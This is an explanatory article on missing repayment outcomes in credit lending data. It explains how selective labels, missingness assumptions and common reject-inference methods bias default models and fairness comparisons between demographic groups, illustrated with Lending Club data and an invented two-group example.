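# Missing repayment outcomes in credit lending data: how they bias credit models and comparisons between groups

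## How repayment records come to lack the outcomes of rejected applicants

Credit scoring uses statistical models to estimate how likely a loan applicant is to default (roughly, to fail to repay as agreed). Banks, card issuers and online lenders use these estimates to decide whom to lend to, how much, and at what interest rate. To build a model, a lender searches the records of its old loans for facts, such as income, debts and past missed payments, that distinguish borrowers who repaid from those who did not. The usual tool is logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of these facts into a probability of default. The lender then runs the model on everyone who applies.

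A lender finds out whether someone repays only by lending to them, so its past borrowers are a different group from its new applicants. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses the public files of Lending Club, an American online lender, to assemble 390,644 applications made in 2012. Lending Club issued 53,367 loans to these applicants, and 8,644 of the loans, about 16%, ended in default. Nobody knows whether the other 337,277 applicants would have repaid. A model trained on the issued loans also has to score people like the rejected applicants, and whether it can do that depends mostly on why Lending Club rejected them.

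### From application form to repayment record

A loan applicant fills in a form, and the lender usually adds a report from a credit bureau, a company that collects people's borrowing histories. X denotes all the features the lender records, and G denotes the applicant's demographic group, which American lenders outside the mortgage market generally may not ask about. An existing model turns X into a score. *Reject Inference Methods in Credit Scoring* (Ehrhardt, Biernacki and colleagues, 2021) describes a process in which the lender accepts applicants whose score clears a cut-off, unless an "expert" rule (such as one against too much existing debt) or a human operator intervenes. An override is a human decision that departs from the model's recommendation.

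Approved applicants who don't take out the loan also leave no repayment record. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) audited an American online lender and found that only 14.7% of approved applicants took the offer. Mortgage lenders lose approved applicants too. *A Stagnant Mortgage Market* (Richardson, 2026) sorts the 13.5 million applications they received in the United States in 2025 into loans made, denials and "fallout", which covers applications that the borrower withdrew, never completed, or let drop after approval. The South Carolina Department of Consumer Affairs' *2025 Mortgage Log Data Report* (2026) covers 200,286 applications. Lenders approved about 64% of them and denied 18%, and applicants withdrew nearly as many as lenders denied.

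The lender then has to choose how to define repayment. Banasik and Crook (2007), in *Reject Inference, Augmentation and Sample Selection*, used data in which a "bad" borrower was one whose account the lender sent to debt recovery within 12 months of first credit. *Hidden Tails* instead compares loans that Lending Club wrote off or marked as in default with loans that borrowers paid in full, and leaves out loans with neither outcome. Someone who stops paying in month 20 is therefore good under the first definition and bad under the second.

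Let Y = 1 stand for default and Y = 0 for repayment. Let R = 1 when the lender granted the loan and saw the outcome, and R = 0 otherwise. Most applicants with R = 0 were rejected, but some were approved and went elsewhere. Some applicants with R = 1 were rejected by the score, but an operator financed them anyway. For this reason, Ehrhardt and colleagues prefer to speak of "financed" and "not financed" applicants. They also point out that the common assumption that rejected people would have repaid worse than accepted ones, all else equal, fails both for approved applicants who went elsewhere and for those financed despite the score.

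*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes two readings of the repayment outcome Y for a person who never had the loan. Either Y exists but is hidden, or it is undefined unless the loan is made. Work on credit mostly takes the first reading, so Y for a rejected applicant is what would have happened if the lender had approved the loan. This definition is coherent but slightly imprecise, because the outcome may well depend on the amount and interest rate of a loan whose terms were never set.

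Statisticians and computer scientists use the term selective labels for outcomes that an observer sees only for cases that received a particular decision. The standard example outside lending is bail. As *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) explains, a court learns whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if the judge releases that defendant. Selective labels affect the testing of models as well as their training, because the evaluation data come from the same decision system that one hopes to improve. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes this as the core problem.

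Ignoring the missing outcomes produces an approved-only model, one trained only on borrowers who received loans (older papers call it "known good-bad"). The model has to score the applicant population, which is everyone who applies, approved or rejected. Reject inference is any method that adds the rejected applicants back with guessed or modelled outcomes. Blattner and Nelson (2021) observe in *How Costly is Noise?* that dropping these applicants remains common, including when lenders and researchers measure how well a credit score works.

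### What approval reveals about repayment

Dropping the rejected applicants is sometimes harmless. The statisticians Roderick Little and Donald Rubin worked out the vocabulary for saying when. Outcomes are missing completely at random (MCAR) if approval is unrelated to anything about the applicant:

P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1)

If a lender approved applicants by lottery, outcomes would be missing purely by chance. Ehrhardt and colleagues set this case aside as unrealistic for ordinary lending, as do Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues in *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024).

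Outcomes are missing at random (MAR) if, given the recorded features, approval carries no further information about default:

P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1 | X)

The name "missing at random" (MAR) misleads many readers, because approvals need not be random. A lender that rejects everyone below a certain score satisfies MAR, provided that X contains everything used to compute the score.

Outcomes are missing not at random (MNAR) if the equality fails, so that even among applicants with identical recorded features, those who would default had a different chance of approval from those who would repay:

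P(R = 1 | X, Y) ≠ P(R = 1 | X)

This happens whenever the lender acted on something related to repayment that X does not contain, even though the lender could not know in advance who would repay.

Bayes' rule shows why the distinction matters. The default rate that a lender observes among approved borrowers with features X is

P(Y = 1 | X, R = 1) = P(Y = 1 | X) × P(R = 1 | X, Y = 1) / P(R = 1 | X)

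Under MAR, the final fraction equals one, and the observed rate is the true rate for all applicants with those features. A model trained only on approved applicants then estimates the right quantity, though with more noise because it has fewer people to learn from. This also assumes that the model has the right form, since a straight line fitted to low-risk applicants can miss a bend that begins among high-risk ones. Under MNAR, the fraction differs from one. If would-be defaulters had a lower chance of approval than their recorded features imply, the fraction is below one and the approved records understate risk.

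Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, writes the approval process as a logistic model, which makes the departure from MAR a single number:

log-odds of R = 1, given X and Y = γ₀ + γ_X X + γ_Y Y

When γ_Y is zero, the outcomes are MAR. With Y = 1 for default, a negative γ_Y means that a future defaulter was less likely to get the loan than a future repayer with the same file. The difficulty is that the lender's files do not reveal γ_Y. Split the default rate for applicants with features X into its two parts:

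P(Y = 1 | X) = P(Y = 1 | X, R = 1) P(R = 1 | X) + P(Y = 1 | X, R = 0) P(R = 0 | X)

The lender can estimate every term on the right except P(Y = 1 | X, R = 0), the default rate that the unfinanced applicants would have had. Any value from 0 to 1 for this rate fits the observed data equally well. Ehrhardt and colleagues therefore conclude that no test can tell MAR from MNAR on such records. An analyst who believes the data are MAR, or that they are MNAR, has to argue from knowledge of how the lender made its decisions or make further assumptions.

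MAR is also of little use for applicants who had no chance of approval. Overlap is the condition that every kind of applicant had some chance of approval, or P(R = 1 | X) > 0 for every X. In 2012, Lending Club required a score of at least 660 on the FICO scale, the best-known American credit score. *Hidden Tails* finds that all 53,367 loans came from the 186,644 applications at or above that line, and the remaining 204,000 applications produced none. MAR implies that a rejected applicant with a score of 600 would have repaid like approved borrowers with the same score, but there were no such borrowers to learn from. A strict cut-off makes MAR most believable but eliminates overlap. If staff bend the rules, the lender gets some overlap, but MAR becomes less believable.

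### The same approvals under different columns

Whether outcomes are missing at random (MAR) or missing not at random (MNAR) depends on both the approval decisions and the list of recorded features. Changing the list can therefore change the classification even when every decision stays the same.

Banasik and Crook work through this with County Court Judgments, English court orders over unpaid debts. Suppose a bank applied its scoring rule to every applicant without exception, and the rule used these judgments. If the new model includes them and everything else in the old rule that bears on default, the outcomes are MAR. If it leaves them out and they predict default, the outcomes are MNAR. The modeller may have to leave them out, because when a bank rejects everyone with a judgment, no borrower in the records has one and its effect cannot be estimated. With such a rule, the data are MAR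 without overlap if the modeller keeps the judgments column, and MNAR if the modeller deletes it.

Demographic group works in the same way. Suppose that a lender once set a higher bar for women than for men, and otherwise looked only at X. Then

P(R = 1 | X, G, Y) = P(R = 1 | X, G), yet P(R = 1 | X, Y) ≠ P(R = 1 | X)

The outcomes are MAR given X and G, but MNAR given X alone. The latter requires that group influenced approval and that group predicts default among people with the same X. If women and men with identical files default at the same rate, then knowing that someone was approved under the biased standard is informative about their sex but not about their repayment, and the outcomes stay MAR without G. An analyst with no record of G therefore cannot fix the problem by handling X carefully, and may not be able to tell whether there is one.

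Public data often limit analysts to a few variables. *Peer-to-peer loan acceptance and default prediction with artificial intelligence* describes Lending Club files in which accepted loans originally had 150 features and rejected applications had nine. Comparisons between the two groups can use only the features they share, and assuming that outcomes are missing at random (MAR) given a handful of features is a much stronger claim than assuming MAR given everything the lender saw.

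### Where unrecorded reasons come from

The literature mentions overrides most often as a source of data missing not at random (MNAR). In *Réintégration des refusés en Credit Scoring*, Ehrhardt, Biernacki and colleagues (2019) called MNAR the most plausible case in credit scoring, because customer advisers can draw on predictive facts that never enter X. In 2021, the same team was somewhat more accepting of the assumption that data are missing at random (MAR). They considered it realistic when a score and a cut-off decide the application, but doubtful when an operator adds a judgement that is "often intangible".

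If the operators judge well, their overrides bias the records in one direction. An operator who rejects an applicant with a good score after an alarming phone call removes a likely defaulter from the approved group, and one who accepts an applicant with a poor score after seeing proof of a new job adds a likely repayer. Both kinds of override make approved borrowers safer on average than other applicants with the same X, so a model trained only on approved borrowers will underestimate the default risk of applicants in general.

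But operators may judge badly. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), which considers human lenders who overrule a model's uncertain predictions, notes that a refusal may reflect information the model lacks, but may also reflect prejudice or an unwarranted distrust of uncertain predictions. These reasons have quite different effects on estimates of default. Prejudice against a trait unrelated to repayment wrongs the applicant but leaves the outcomes missing at random (MAR).

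Lenders can also lose access to features over time. Kozodoi and colleagues give the example of a lender whose old scorecard used data that are no longer available because of a new privacy rule or a change of data supplier. The old approvals depended on those data, but the new feature set X does not contain them. Kozodoi and colleagues accept that outcomes can still be missing at random (MAR) after a scorecard changes, if the lender has documented every change and knows its past policy completely.

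Past discrimination is a special case of a dropped feature. In *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms*, Kumar, Hines and Dickerson (2022) recall testimony to the US Congress that lenders required single women to find a male co-signer for a mortgage. They also describe redlining, in which lenders marked out neighbourhoods where people of colour lived and refused to lend there. Neighbourhood is a proxy for group, meaning a feature so closely related to group that using it has much the same effect. Approvals under such policies depended on G, either directly or through a proxy, and a later data file may contain neither.

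Applicants also affect which outcomes are recorded. According to Coots and colleagues, lower-risk borrowers often decline an offer or shop for better terms, so the people who sign are riskier on average than all the people the lender approved. This works against the effect of good overrides, so the net direction of the distortion is unclear for a lender that has plenty of both. The missing outcomes are MNAR to the extent that X fails to explain who leaves, for instance because a competitor made a better offer based on information the first lender never had. The share of approved applicants who take the offer also differs by group. In the same audit, it was 13.4% for White applicants, 16.4% for Black applicants and 18.8% for Hispanic applicants.

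Last, a loan can end or drop out of the data before its outcome is clear. Kozodoi and colleagues count early repayment as a cause of MNAR because it censors the record, meaning that observation stops before a default could occur. If a borrower repays a three-year loan in month five, the data can't show whether they would have defaulted in months six to thirty-six, and people who can repay early probably differ from others with the same application form. Loans that are still running also lack a final outcome. *Peer-to-peer loan acceptance and default prediction with artificial intelligence* discards almost 800,000 of some 1.6 million accepted loans because their status was "current". The recently issued loans that have already ended are early defaults and early payoffs, so their default rate may differ from that of all loans issued that year. *Hidden Tails* uses 2012 loans in files that run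 to 2018, which gives the loans time to finish.

### People who never reach the rejected pile

Reject inference can use only the rejected applicants a lender has on file, which leaves out people who never applied. Richardson remarks that would-be home buyers who can see that they cannot afford current prices and rates increasingly do not apply, so they are absent from the mortgage data. This applies even more to people who have never had credit. Kumar and colleagues cite the US Federal Trade Commission on consumers whom lenders had deemed "unscorable" because they lacked a credit history, even though they paid their rent on time or owned a car. Such people have thin or empty bureau reports and good reason to expect a refusal. Many will not apply, and a traditional model may have nothing to score for those who do.

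Most rejected applicants thought they had a chance of approval. Even if a lender knew how all of them would have repaid, it would still have to guess about the people it might attract by advertising differently or accepting other evidence of creditworthiness. Some lenders do reach such people. In *Enhancing credit scoring accuracy with a comprehensive evaluation of alternative data*, 30% of the 356,255 borrowers had no credit bureau record.

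### Measures of accuracy and fairness

The AUC, or area under the curve, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen repayer, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Coots and colleagues rebuilt their lender's risk model and obtained 0.665, so it ranked such pairs correctly about two times in three. (Some lenders quote the Gini index instead, which is twice the AUC minus one, here 0.33.) An AUC applies only to the group it is computed on, and this one was computed on funded borrowers, after the lender had already rejected the applicants it thought worst.

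A model is calibrated if its predicted default rates match the actual rates. For example, about 10% of the people to whom it assigns a 10% risk should default. A model can be calibrated overall or within each group. The rebuilt model of Coots and colleagues, which did not use race or sex, was well calibrated for White, Asian and Hispanic borrowers, but it underestimated default among Black borrowers and slightly overestimated it among women. These gaps are evidence that group (G) can predict default among people with the same X, which is one of the two conditions under which leaving out G turns MAR into MNAR.

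Demographic parity requires a model to approve the same share of applicants in every group. It does not depend on who would repay, so a lender can check it on all applicants without knowing any repayment outcomes. The mortgage-data vendor iEmergent reports that in 2025 about 40% of applications from non-Hispanic White borrowers did not end in a funded loan, compared with more than 50% for Black applicants. This is a parity gap in funded loans, caused partly by lenders' refusals and partly by withdrawals and incomplete paperwork.

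Equal opportunity requires that people who would repay be approved at the same rate in every group. In notation, P(A = 1 | Y = 0, G) must be the same for every group, where A = 1 means that the model being examined approves the applicant. If 100 men and 100 women would all repay, a lender that approves 80 of the men and 60 of the women violates equal opportunity, whatever its overall approval rates. Checking this on real applicants requires counting the people the lender refused who would have repaid, but the lender has no repayment outcomes for those it refused. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* calls it naive to compute such a disparity from accepted people alone, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research in which tests on approved applicants misrepresented both the accuracy and the fairness of lending algorithms for the full applicant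 population.

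## A worked example: two groups with the same default rate and different records

In this invented example, we can specify whether each applicant would repay, including those the lender rejects. The lender receives 1,000 applications from group A and 1,000 from group B. All applicants have identical recorded features X, and in each group 200 would default and 800 would repay. Based on this information, every applicant has the same 20% risk of default. The lender sees outcomes only for the loans it makes, and its staff base approvals partly on things they notice but don't record.

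### How approval shifts the odds of default

Odds are easier to work with here than rates. The odds of default are the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment, so a default rate of 20% means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Bayes' rule, used earlier for the default rate among approved borrowers, gives their repayment rate in the same way:

P(Y = 0 | X, R = 1) = P(Y = 0 | X) × P(R = 1 | X, Y = 0) / P(R = 1 | X)

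Dividing the formula for the default rate by this one cancels the overall approval rate, P(R = 1 | X), and leaves

odds of default among approved borrowers = true odds of default × h

where h = P(R = 1 | X, Y = 1) / P(R = 1 | X, Y = 0)

So h is a defaulter's chance of approval divided by a repayer's. If outcomes are missing at random (MAR), h equals one and approved borrowers have the same default odds as other applicants with the same features. If h is 0.5, the default odds among approved borrowers are half the true odds. Multiplying both approval chances by the same factor doesn't change h. Approving 80% of repayers and 40% of defaulters gives the same h as approving 8% and 4%, although the stricter lender has a tenth as many loans to learn from.

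Logistic regression models the logarithm of the odds, so multiplying the odds by h adds log h. Bartlett, Harel and Carpenter (2015), in *Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Exposure Odds Ratios in Complete Records Logistic Regression*, show how this affects medical studies that drop incomplete records. If the chance of a complete record depends only on the outcome, the model's intercept (its baseline risk) is wrong but its other coefficients are right. If the chance also depends on one other variable, that variable's coefficient is wrong too. These results hold when outcomes are missing not at random (MNAR), provided the logistic model has the right form.

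An approved-only model can therefore have the right weights for income and past arrears and still understate everyone's risk. An error in the intercept alone doesn't change how the model ranks applicants, so it doesn't affect the AUC. Whenever h differs between groups, the weight on group is also wrong, which changes the ranking.

### What a 15% cut-off does to each group

Suppose that most group A applicants already bank with the lender, and its staff know a good deal about them. The staff approve 80% of the applicants who would repay and 40% of those who would default, which makes 640 good loans and 80 bad ones. The default rate among group A's borrowers is 80/720, or 11.1%. The odds rule gives the same answer, since the odds of default are 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, and 0.125/1.125 is 11.1%.

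Group B's applicants are strangers to the staff, and the staff's impressions don't help predict who will repay. The staff approve 50% of the repayers and 50% of the defaulters, making 400 good loans and 100 bad ones. Here h is one, and 20% of the borrowers default, which matches the group's true default rate.

The lender now trains a model on these 1,220 loans, with group as a feature, and uses only its predictions to decide on applications. The model predicts a default risk of 11.1% for every applicant in group A and 20% for every applicant in group B. In the terms of Bartlett and colleagues, it estimates that belonging to group B doubles the odds of default, when the true effect of group is nil. With a cut-off of 15%, the lender accepts all of group A and rejects all of group B. It therefore approves all 800 repayers in group A and none of the 800 in group B, the largest possible violation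 of equal opportunity.

The lender also loses money. Group A's past borrowers had a low default rate because staff screened out many of the bad risks. The model predicts the same 11.1% rate for new group A borrowers, who no longer go through that screening, and 20% of them will default. Testing the model on past borrowers would not have revealed the error, because 11.1% of group A's past borrowers did default.

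Now the staff learn to judge group B's applicants well, but they dislike lending to them and require strong evidence that they will repay. They approve only 40% of the repayers and 10% of the defaulters, which makes 320 good loans and 20 bad ones, a default rate of 5.9% (h is 0.25). Group B now looks about half as risky as group A, although the staff approve 34% of its applicants and 72% of group A's. A 10% cut-off on these default rates would admit all of group B and exclude all of group A.

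Rambachan and Roth (2019) call this bias reversal and prove a general version of it in *Bias In, Bias Out?*. Their main example is police searches. Officers search pedestrians who seem likely to carry contraband, judging partly by behaviour that nobody records, and a biased officer searches African Americans on weaker suspicion. The officer therefore searches more innocent people in that group, which lowers the risk that a model trained on searches predicts for the group. In lending, a biased loan officer sets a higher standard for the group, so the few applicants who are approved are unusually safe. In both settings, more bias against a group makes the model's predictions for that group more favourable or leaves them unchanged.

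The result depends on how the model uses the records. Rambachan and Roth point out that "bias in, bias out" holds again if the modeller trains the model to imitate the human decisions, or fills in an unfavourable outcome for everyone the humans passed over. A lender that counted every rejected applicant as a defaulter would estimate a default rate of 36% for group A and 68% for group B, which its staff disliked. The result also depends on the form the discrimination takes. Rambachan and Roth model a decision-maker who judges both groups well but holds one to a different standard, and they warn that their conclusions may change if the decision-maker instead judges one group less accurately. In the original version, the staff judged group B less accurately, and the model disadvantaged the group that the staff had treated worse.

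In both versions, h differed from one because staff acted on unrecorded signs of default. Researchers have tried to estimate how strongly approval depended on repayment for a German bank and for Lending Club, but in an invented example we can calculate it directly. For group A, the odds of approval are 4 for a repayer and 2/3 for a defaulter, so γ_Y in Bücker's approval model is log(1/6), or about −1.8.

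### When the model leaves out group

The records can mislead even if staff have no insight into who will repay. Suppose that two groups of 1,000 applicants again have identical X, but 10% of one group would default and 30% of the other. The lender approves 90% of the safer group and 30% of the riskier group, and within each group, approval is unrelated to repayment. A model that includes group estimates both default rates correctly, since 90 of 900 borrowers default in the safer group and 90 of 300 in the riskier one.

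A model that doesn't use group membership pools the two groups. With 180 defaults among 1,200 loans, it gives everyone a risk of 15%, while the true rate among all 2,000 applicants is 20%. In the pooled data, a defaulter had a 45% chance of approval and a repayer a 63.75% chance, so h is about 0.71. The outcomes are MAR given X and G, but MNAR given X alone. The direction of the error depends on which group the lender favoured. If it had approved 30% of the safer group and 90% of the riskier one, the pooled default rate would have been 25%.

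*The Importance of Modeling Data Missingness in Algorithmic Fairness* (Goel, Amayuelas and colleagues, 2020) proves the general result using causal graphs, which are diagrams whose arrows show what influences what. Suppose an automated rule used X and group, and group also affects repayment directly. The default rate given both X and group can then be estimated from approved cases, but a naive estimate of the rate given X alone stays wrong however many cases there are. The paper assumes that rejected applicants leave no record. A lender that has kept the application files, with group recorded, knows that half its applicants came from each group, so it can average 10% and 30% equally and get 20%. A lender that is not allowed to record group cannot make this correction.

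Recording group does not help if staff also used unrecorded facts directly related to repayment. Goel and colleagues prove that, in that case, even the default rate given X and group cannot be recovered from the approved cases. This happened with group A in the earlier example, where the model's risk estimates were wrong even though group was a feature.

### Bounds that need no assumptions

The true default rate of 20% was an invention. A real lender in the same position would know that, of group A's 1,000 applicants, 640 repaid, 80 defaulted and 280 had no loan. For group B (in the original version, with 50% approved) it would have 400, 100 and 500. The economist Charles Manski asked what one can conclude from such data before making any assumption about the missing outcomes. The lowest possible default rate supposes that every missing outcome is a repayment, and the highest supposes that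 every one is a default. In the form that Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, gives:

P(Y = 1 | R = 1) P(R = 1) ≤ P(Y = 1) ≤ P(Y = 1 | R = 1) P(R = 1) + P(R = 0)

This gives 8% to 36% for group A and 10% to 60% for group B. The width of each interval, 28 points for A and 50 for B, is the share of applicants without an outcome. A million more applicants would not narrow the intervals if the lender approved them in the same way. Statisticians call the default rate partially identified because the data rule out some values but are compatible with more than one.

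The gap between the groups, B minus A, is less certain than either rate. It could be as low as −26 points, if B's rate is 10% and A's is 36%, or as high as +52 points, if B's is 60% and A's is 8%. Both extremes are possible because nothing in the data connects the missing outcomes of one group with those of the other. So the lender cannot tell from its records which group is riskier, or by how much. If it had relied only on the outcomes of its approved borrowers, it would have reported a gap of 8.9 points.

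The idea was slow to catch on because the intervals are this wide. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran tried such bounds on surveys with missing answers in 1953 and gave them up because they were often so wide. Manski later revived the idea for outcomes that researchers see for only some people. One of his examples, which *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) retells, is the chance that a homeless person has a home six months later. Researchers have since computed bounds for real applicants to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia.

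### What extra assumptions add

The natural way to narrow the bounds is to assume that rejected applicants are at least as risky as approved ones with the same features. The lowest possible default rate for each group then rises to the rate among its borrowers. Group A's interval becomes 11.1% to 36%, and group B's becomes 20% to 60%. The gap lies between −16 and +48.9 points, so it could still be zero.

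The assumption is also less reliable than it sounds, because some applicants without a loan were approved but went elsewhere. A textbook chapter, *Partial identification and missing data* (2017), describes a similar problem with assets whose value is known only if they are sold. Unsold assets might be worth less than sold ones because nobody bid enough, or more because their owners held out for a higher price. Assuming either would narrow the bounds, but in opposite directions.

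An analyst who wants a firm answer can assume more, but even an assumption that looks cautious can lead to a false conclusion. Suppose someone at the lender says that a rejected applicant's odds of default are at least as high as an approved borrower's but no more than twice as high. Under this assumption, group A's default rate is between 11.1% and 13.6% and group B's is between 20% and 26.7%, so B appears to be riskier by at least 6.4 percentage points. In fact, the groups are equally risky. The assumption is wrong for group A, where 120 of the 280 rejected applicants would have defaulted, which makes their odds of default six times those of the group's borrowers. Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility" describes this trade-off, in which stronger assumptions make an inference less credible.

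The data can refute some assumptions. They rule out any overall default rate outside the bounds, such as 5% for group A. The two groups could have the same default rate, because their intervals overlap between 10% and 36%, but the data would refute this if the intervals did not overlap. The data can never refute a claim about the missing outcomes themselves, such as the limit of twice the odds. Manski notes that this is also true of MAR.

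Wide bounds are sometimes enough to choose between decision rules. If the lender considered making a bad loan and refusing someone who would have repaid equally serious mistakes, accepting all of group A would be wrong for 8% to 36% of applicants and rejecting them all would be wrong for 64% to 92%, so accepting them is better whatever the missing outcomes are. For group B, the bounds are too wide to show which rule is better. Under a 15% cut-off, which treats a bad loan as much worse than refusing someone who would have repaid, they are too wide for both groups.

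Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, develop this kind of reasoning for comparisons of fairness and accuracy. They count mistakes in the same way and measure fairness by demographic parity, which doesn't depend on repayment. If the data show that the current rule cannot be among the best available, whatever the missing outcomes, they can construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair. The comparison has to use the same missing outcomes for both rules, because assuming the worst for one and the best for the other could make any rule look bad. If the analyst assumes MAR and overlap, the method gives one answer instead of a range.

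### Why a good fit cannot show that outcomes are missing at random

An analyst cannot, in general, avoid these choices by checking whether an MNAR model describes the records better than a MAR model does. *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* (Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues, 2008) proves this. For any MNAR model fitted to incomplete data, an analyst can keep what it implies about the observed part and replace what it implies about the missing part with the prediction that MAR would make. The resulting MAR model fits the observed data exactly as well.

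In the MAR counterpart for group A, the 280 missing outcomes split in the same proportions as the 720 observed ones, into 31.1 defaults and 248.9 repayments. The lender would then have approved 72% of repayers and 72% of defaulters. The table compares this with the truth and the two extremes that define Manski's bounds. Every row implies 640 good loans, 80 bad loans and 280 applicants with no loan.

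| Account of group A | Default rate among the 280 without loans | Default rate among all 1,000 | Repayers approved | Defaulters approved | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 280 would have repaid | 0% | 8% | 69.6% | 100% | 1.44 |
| MAR counterpart | 11.1% | 11.1% | 72% | 72% | 1 |
| Truth in the example | 42.9% | 20% | 80% | 40% | 0.5 |
| All 280 would have defaulted | 100% | 36% | 100% | 22.2% | 0.22 |

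No statistical test on these records can distinguish between the rows. Published tests compare MAR with MNAR, but Molenberghs and colleagues stress that such a test is valid only if its MNAR model is correct, and the data can confirm only that this model fits the observed outcomes. When an MNAR credit model fits better than a particular MAR model, the fair conclusion is that the MAR model was too simple, because some other MAR model fits just as well as the MNAR model.

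Tests get their power from assumptions the analyst adds. Morikawa, Kano and Sugasawa (2026), in *On Ignorability Beyond Missing at Random*, list some that rely on an instrumental variable (loosely, an outside source of variation that the analyst trusts) or on an assumed formula for the chance that an outcome is seen. *Diagnosing and Handling Common Violations of Missing at Random* starts from a causal graph that includes the reasons values are missing.

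Morikawa and colleagues also explain that the MAR counterpart always reproduces the observed data but need not reproduce the population behind them. For group A, it gives a default rate of 11.1% when the true rate is 20%. The paper gives the exact condition under which the counterpart reproduces both. When different people lack different items, this condition is weaker than MAR, so an analysis that assumes MAR can be right about the population even when MAR is false. The condition is the same as MAR if every record is either complete or lacks the same item. Lending records that lack only the repayment outcome fit this pattern, so an analysis of them that assumes MAR is right about the population only if MAR is true.

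Molenberghs and colleagues end up fairly favourable to MAR, because of a survey that could be checked against a later vote. A month before Slovenia voted on independence in December 1990, a government survey asked people whether they favoured it and whether they would vote, and many answered "don't know". The share of yes voters was 69.4% if all the missing answers were counted as no, and 90.4% if all were counted as yes. One earlier analysis that assumed MNAR put it at 78.2%, and the MAR counterparts of the best-fitting models put it at 89.2%. In the plebiscite it was 88.5%. This gives some support to starting from MAR in surveys of this kind. It has less bearing on loans, because lenders choose borrowers by predicting who will repay, and nobody selected the survey's missing answers in a similar way.

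## Crédit Agricole Consumer Finance: what the standard methods of reject inference assume

Crédit Agricole Consumer Finance is a large French lender that makes some of its loans through shops selling electronics and sports goods. According to Ehrhardt and colleagues, whether the lender needed reject inference was for years "a question of personal belief". Banasik and Crook concluded that reject inference could not improve credit models, as did Viennet, Fogelman Soulié and Rognier in *Evaluation de techniques de traitement des refusés pour l'octroi de crédit*, but other studies reported gains.

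Ehrhardt and colleagues, some of whom had worked for the lender, studied four widely used methods and one the lender had developed. They worked out what each method assumes, then tested them on simulated applicants and the lender's own loans. Their results are for logistic regression, which the lender required its modellers to use.

### When an approved-only model needs no correction

Fitting a logistic regression means choosing coefficients, β, that bring predicted defaults into line with actual ones. Write p(X; β) for the predicted probability of default. For each feature in X, and for a constant, the fitted coefficients satisfy

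Σ (Y − p(X; β)) × X = 0

where the sum runs over all the borrowers in the data. Statisticians call these the estimating equations. If X includes a yes/no entry for renting a home, its equation makes the predicted number of defaults among renters equal the actual number.

Suppose outcomes are missing at random (MAR) and the logistic model has the right form, so that some β* gives the true default probability for every X. Among approved borrowers with a given X, the average of Y is then p(X; β*), and the terms of the sum average zero at β*. This is true for each X separately, so with enough loans the fit would approach β* whatever mix of applicants the lender approved, whether mostly renters or mostly homeowners.

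If the model's form is wrong, the mix of borrowers does matter. Suppose the only feature is the number of payments an applicant missed last year, and the true default rates are 5% for none, 10% for one and 40% for two. The lender rejects everyone with two missed payments, so approval depends only on a recorded feature and the outcomes are MAR. But logistic regression multiplies the odds of default by the same factor for each extra missed payment, and the odds rise by a factor of 2.1 between none and one. A model trained on the approved borrowers therefore predicts a default rate of 19% for applicants with two missed payments, less than half the true rate. A model trained on everyone would fit a compromise between the three rates.

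Ehrhardt and colleagues add that selection can bias some other kinds of model, such as decision trees, even when outcomes are missing at random and the model's form is correct.

### Fuzzy augmentation and twins

In fuzzy augmentation, the lender trains an approved-only model and uses it to predict a default probability for each rejected applicant (here meaning anyone without a loan). It adds these applicants to the data with their predicted probabilities as outcomes, so someone with a predicted risk of 30% counts as 0.3 of a default and 0.7 of a repayment. It then retrains the model on everyone.

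The second round of training returns the same coefficients as the first. Let β̂ be the approved-only coefficients. The new estimating equations are

Σ over approved (Y − p(X; β)) × X + Σ over rejected (p(X; β̂) − p(X; β)) × X = 0

β̂ also solves the new equations. At β = β̂, the sum over approved borrowers is zero because that is how the lender found β̂, and every term in the sum over rejected applicants is zero because it subtracts a prediction from itself. Logistic regression has only one solution unless some features duplicate others, so without such duplicates β̂ is the only solution.

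The proof doesn't depend on why the lender rejected applicants or on whether the logistic form is right. The method assumes MAR when it scores rejected applicants as if they had been approved, but it produces the approved-only model whether or not that assumption is true. Software that treats the added rows as real loans will also overstate the precision of the coefficients, which may give the lender false confidence.

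The coefficients stay the same only if both rounds use the same features in the same form. If the modeller regroups ages or incomes after adding the rejected applicants, the coefficients will change, but the added outcomes will come entirely from the approved-only model. Commercial software still offers the method. MathWorks' *Use Reject Inference Techniques with Credit Scorecards*, from its documentation for a 2026 release, demonstrates it as a remedy for the bias of models built only on accepted applicants.

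The lender's own method, twins, also produces the same model as training on approved borrowers alone. The lender's modellers train one model to predict default among approved borrowers and another to predict approval among all applicants. They then use the two scores as the only features in a third model of default, again trained on approved borrowers. Each score is a weighted sum of the original features, so the third model's score is too. The first model already has the best-fitting weights, so the third model reproduces it and gives the approval score no weight. A final round of fuzzy augmentation also changes nothing.

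### Reclassification

Reclassification gives each rejected applicant a definite label, rather than the fractions used in fuzzy augmentation. The lender trains a model on approved applicants only, labels each rejected applicant with the outcome the model predicts is more likely, and trains again on everyone. It may repeat this until the labels stop changing, a procedure related to self-learning in machine learning. Lenders can also choose their own cut-off for a "default" label, which MathWorks calls the hard-cutoff approach.

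Reclassification assumes MAR and treats a probable outcome as a certain one. An applicant with a 45% risk becomes a repayer and one with a 55% risk becomes a defaulter, so the retrained model learns a sharper boundary between them than exists. Ehrhardt and colleagues demonstrated this by simulating 10,000 applicants, half of them defaulters, and rejecting everyone whose predicted risk was above 70%. A model trained only on the approved applicants came very close to one trained on everyone's true outcomes. The model trained with reclassified applicants gave predictions too close to 0 and 1, and more data would not have corrected them.

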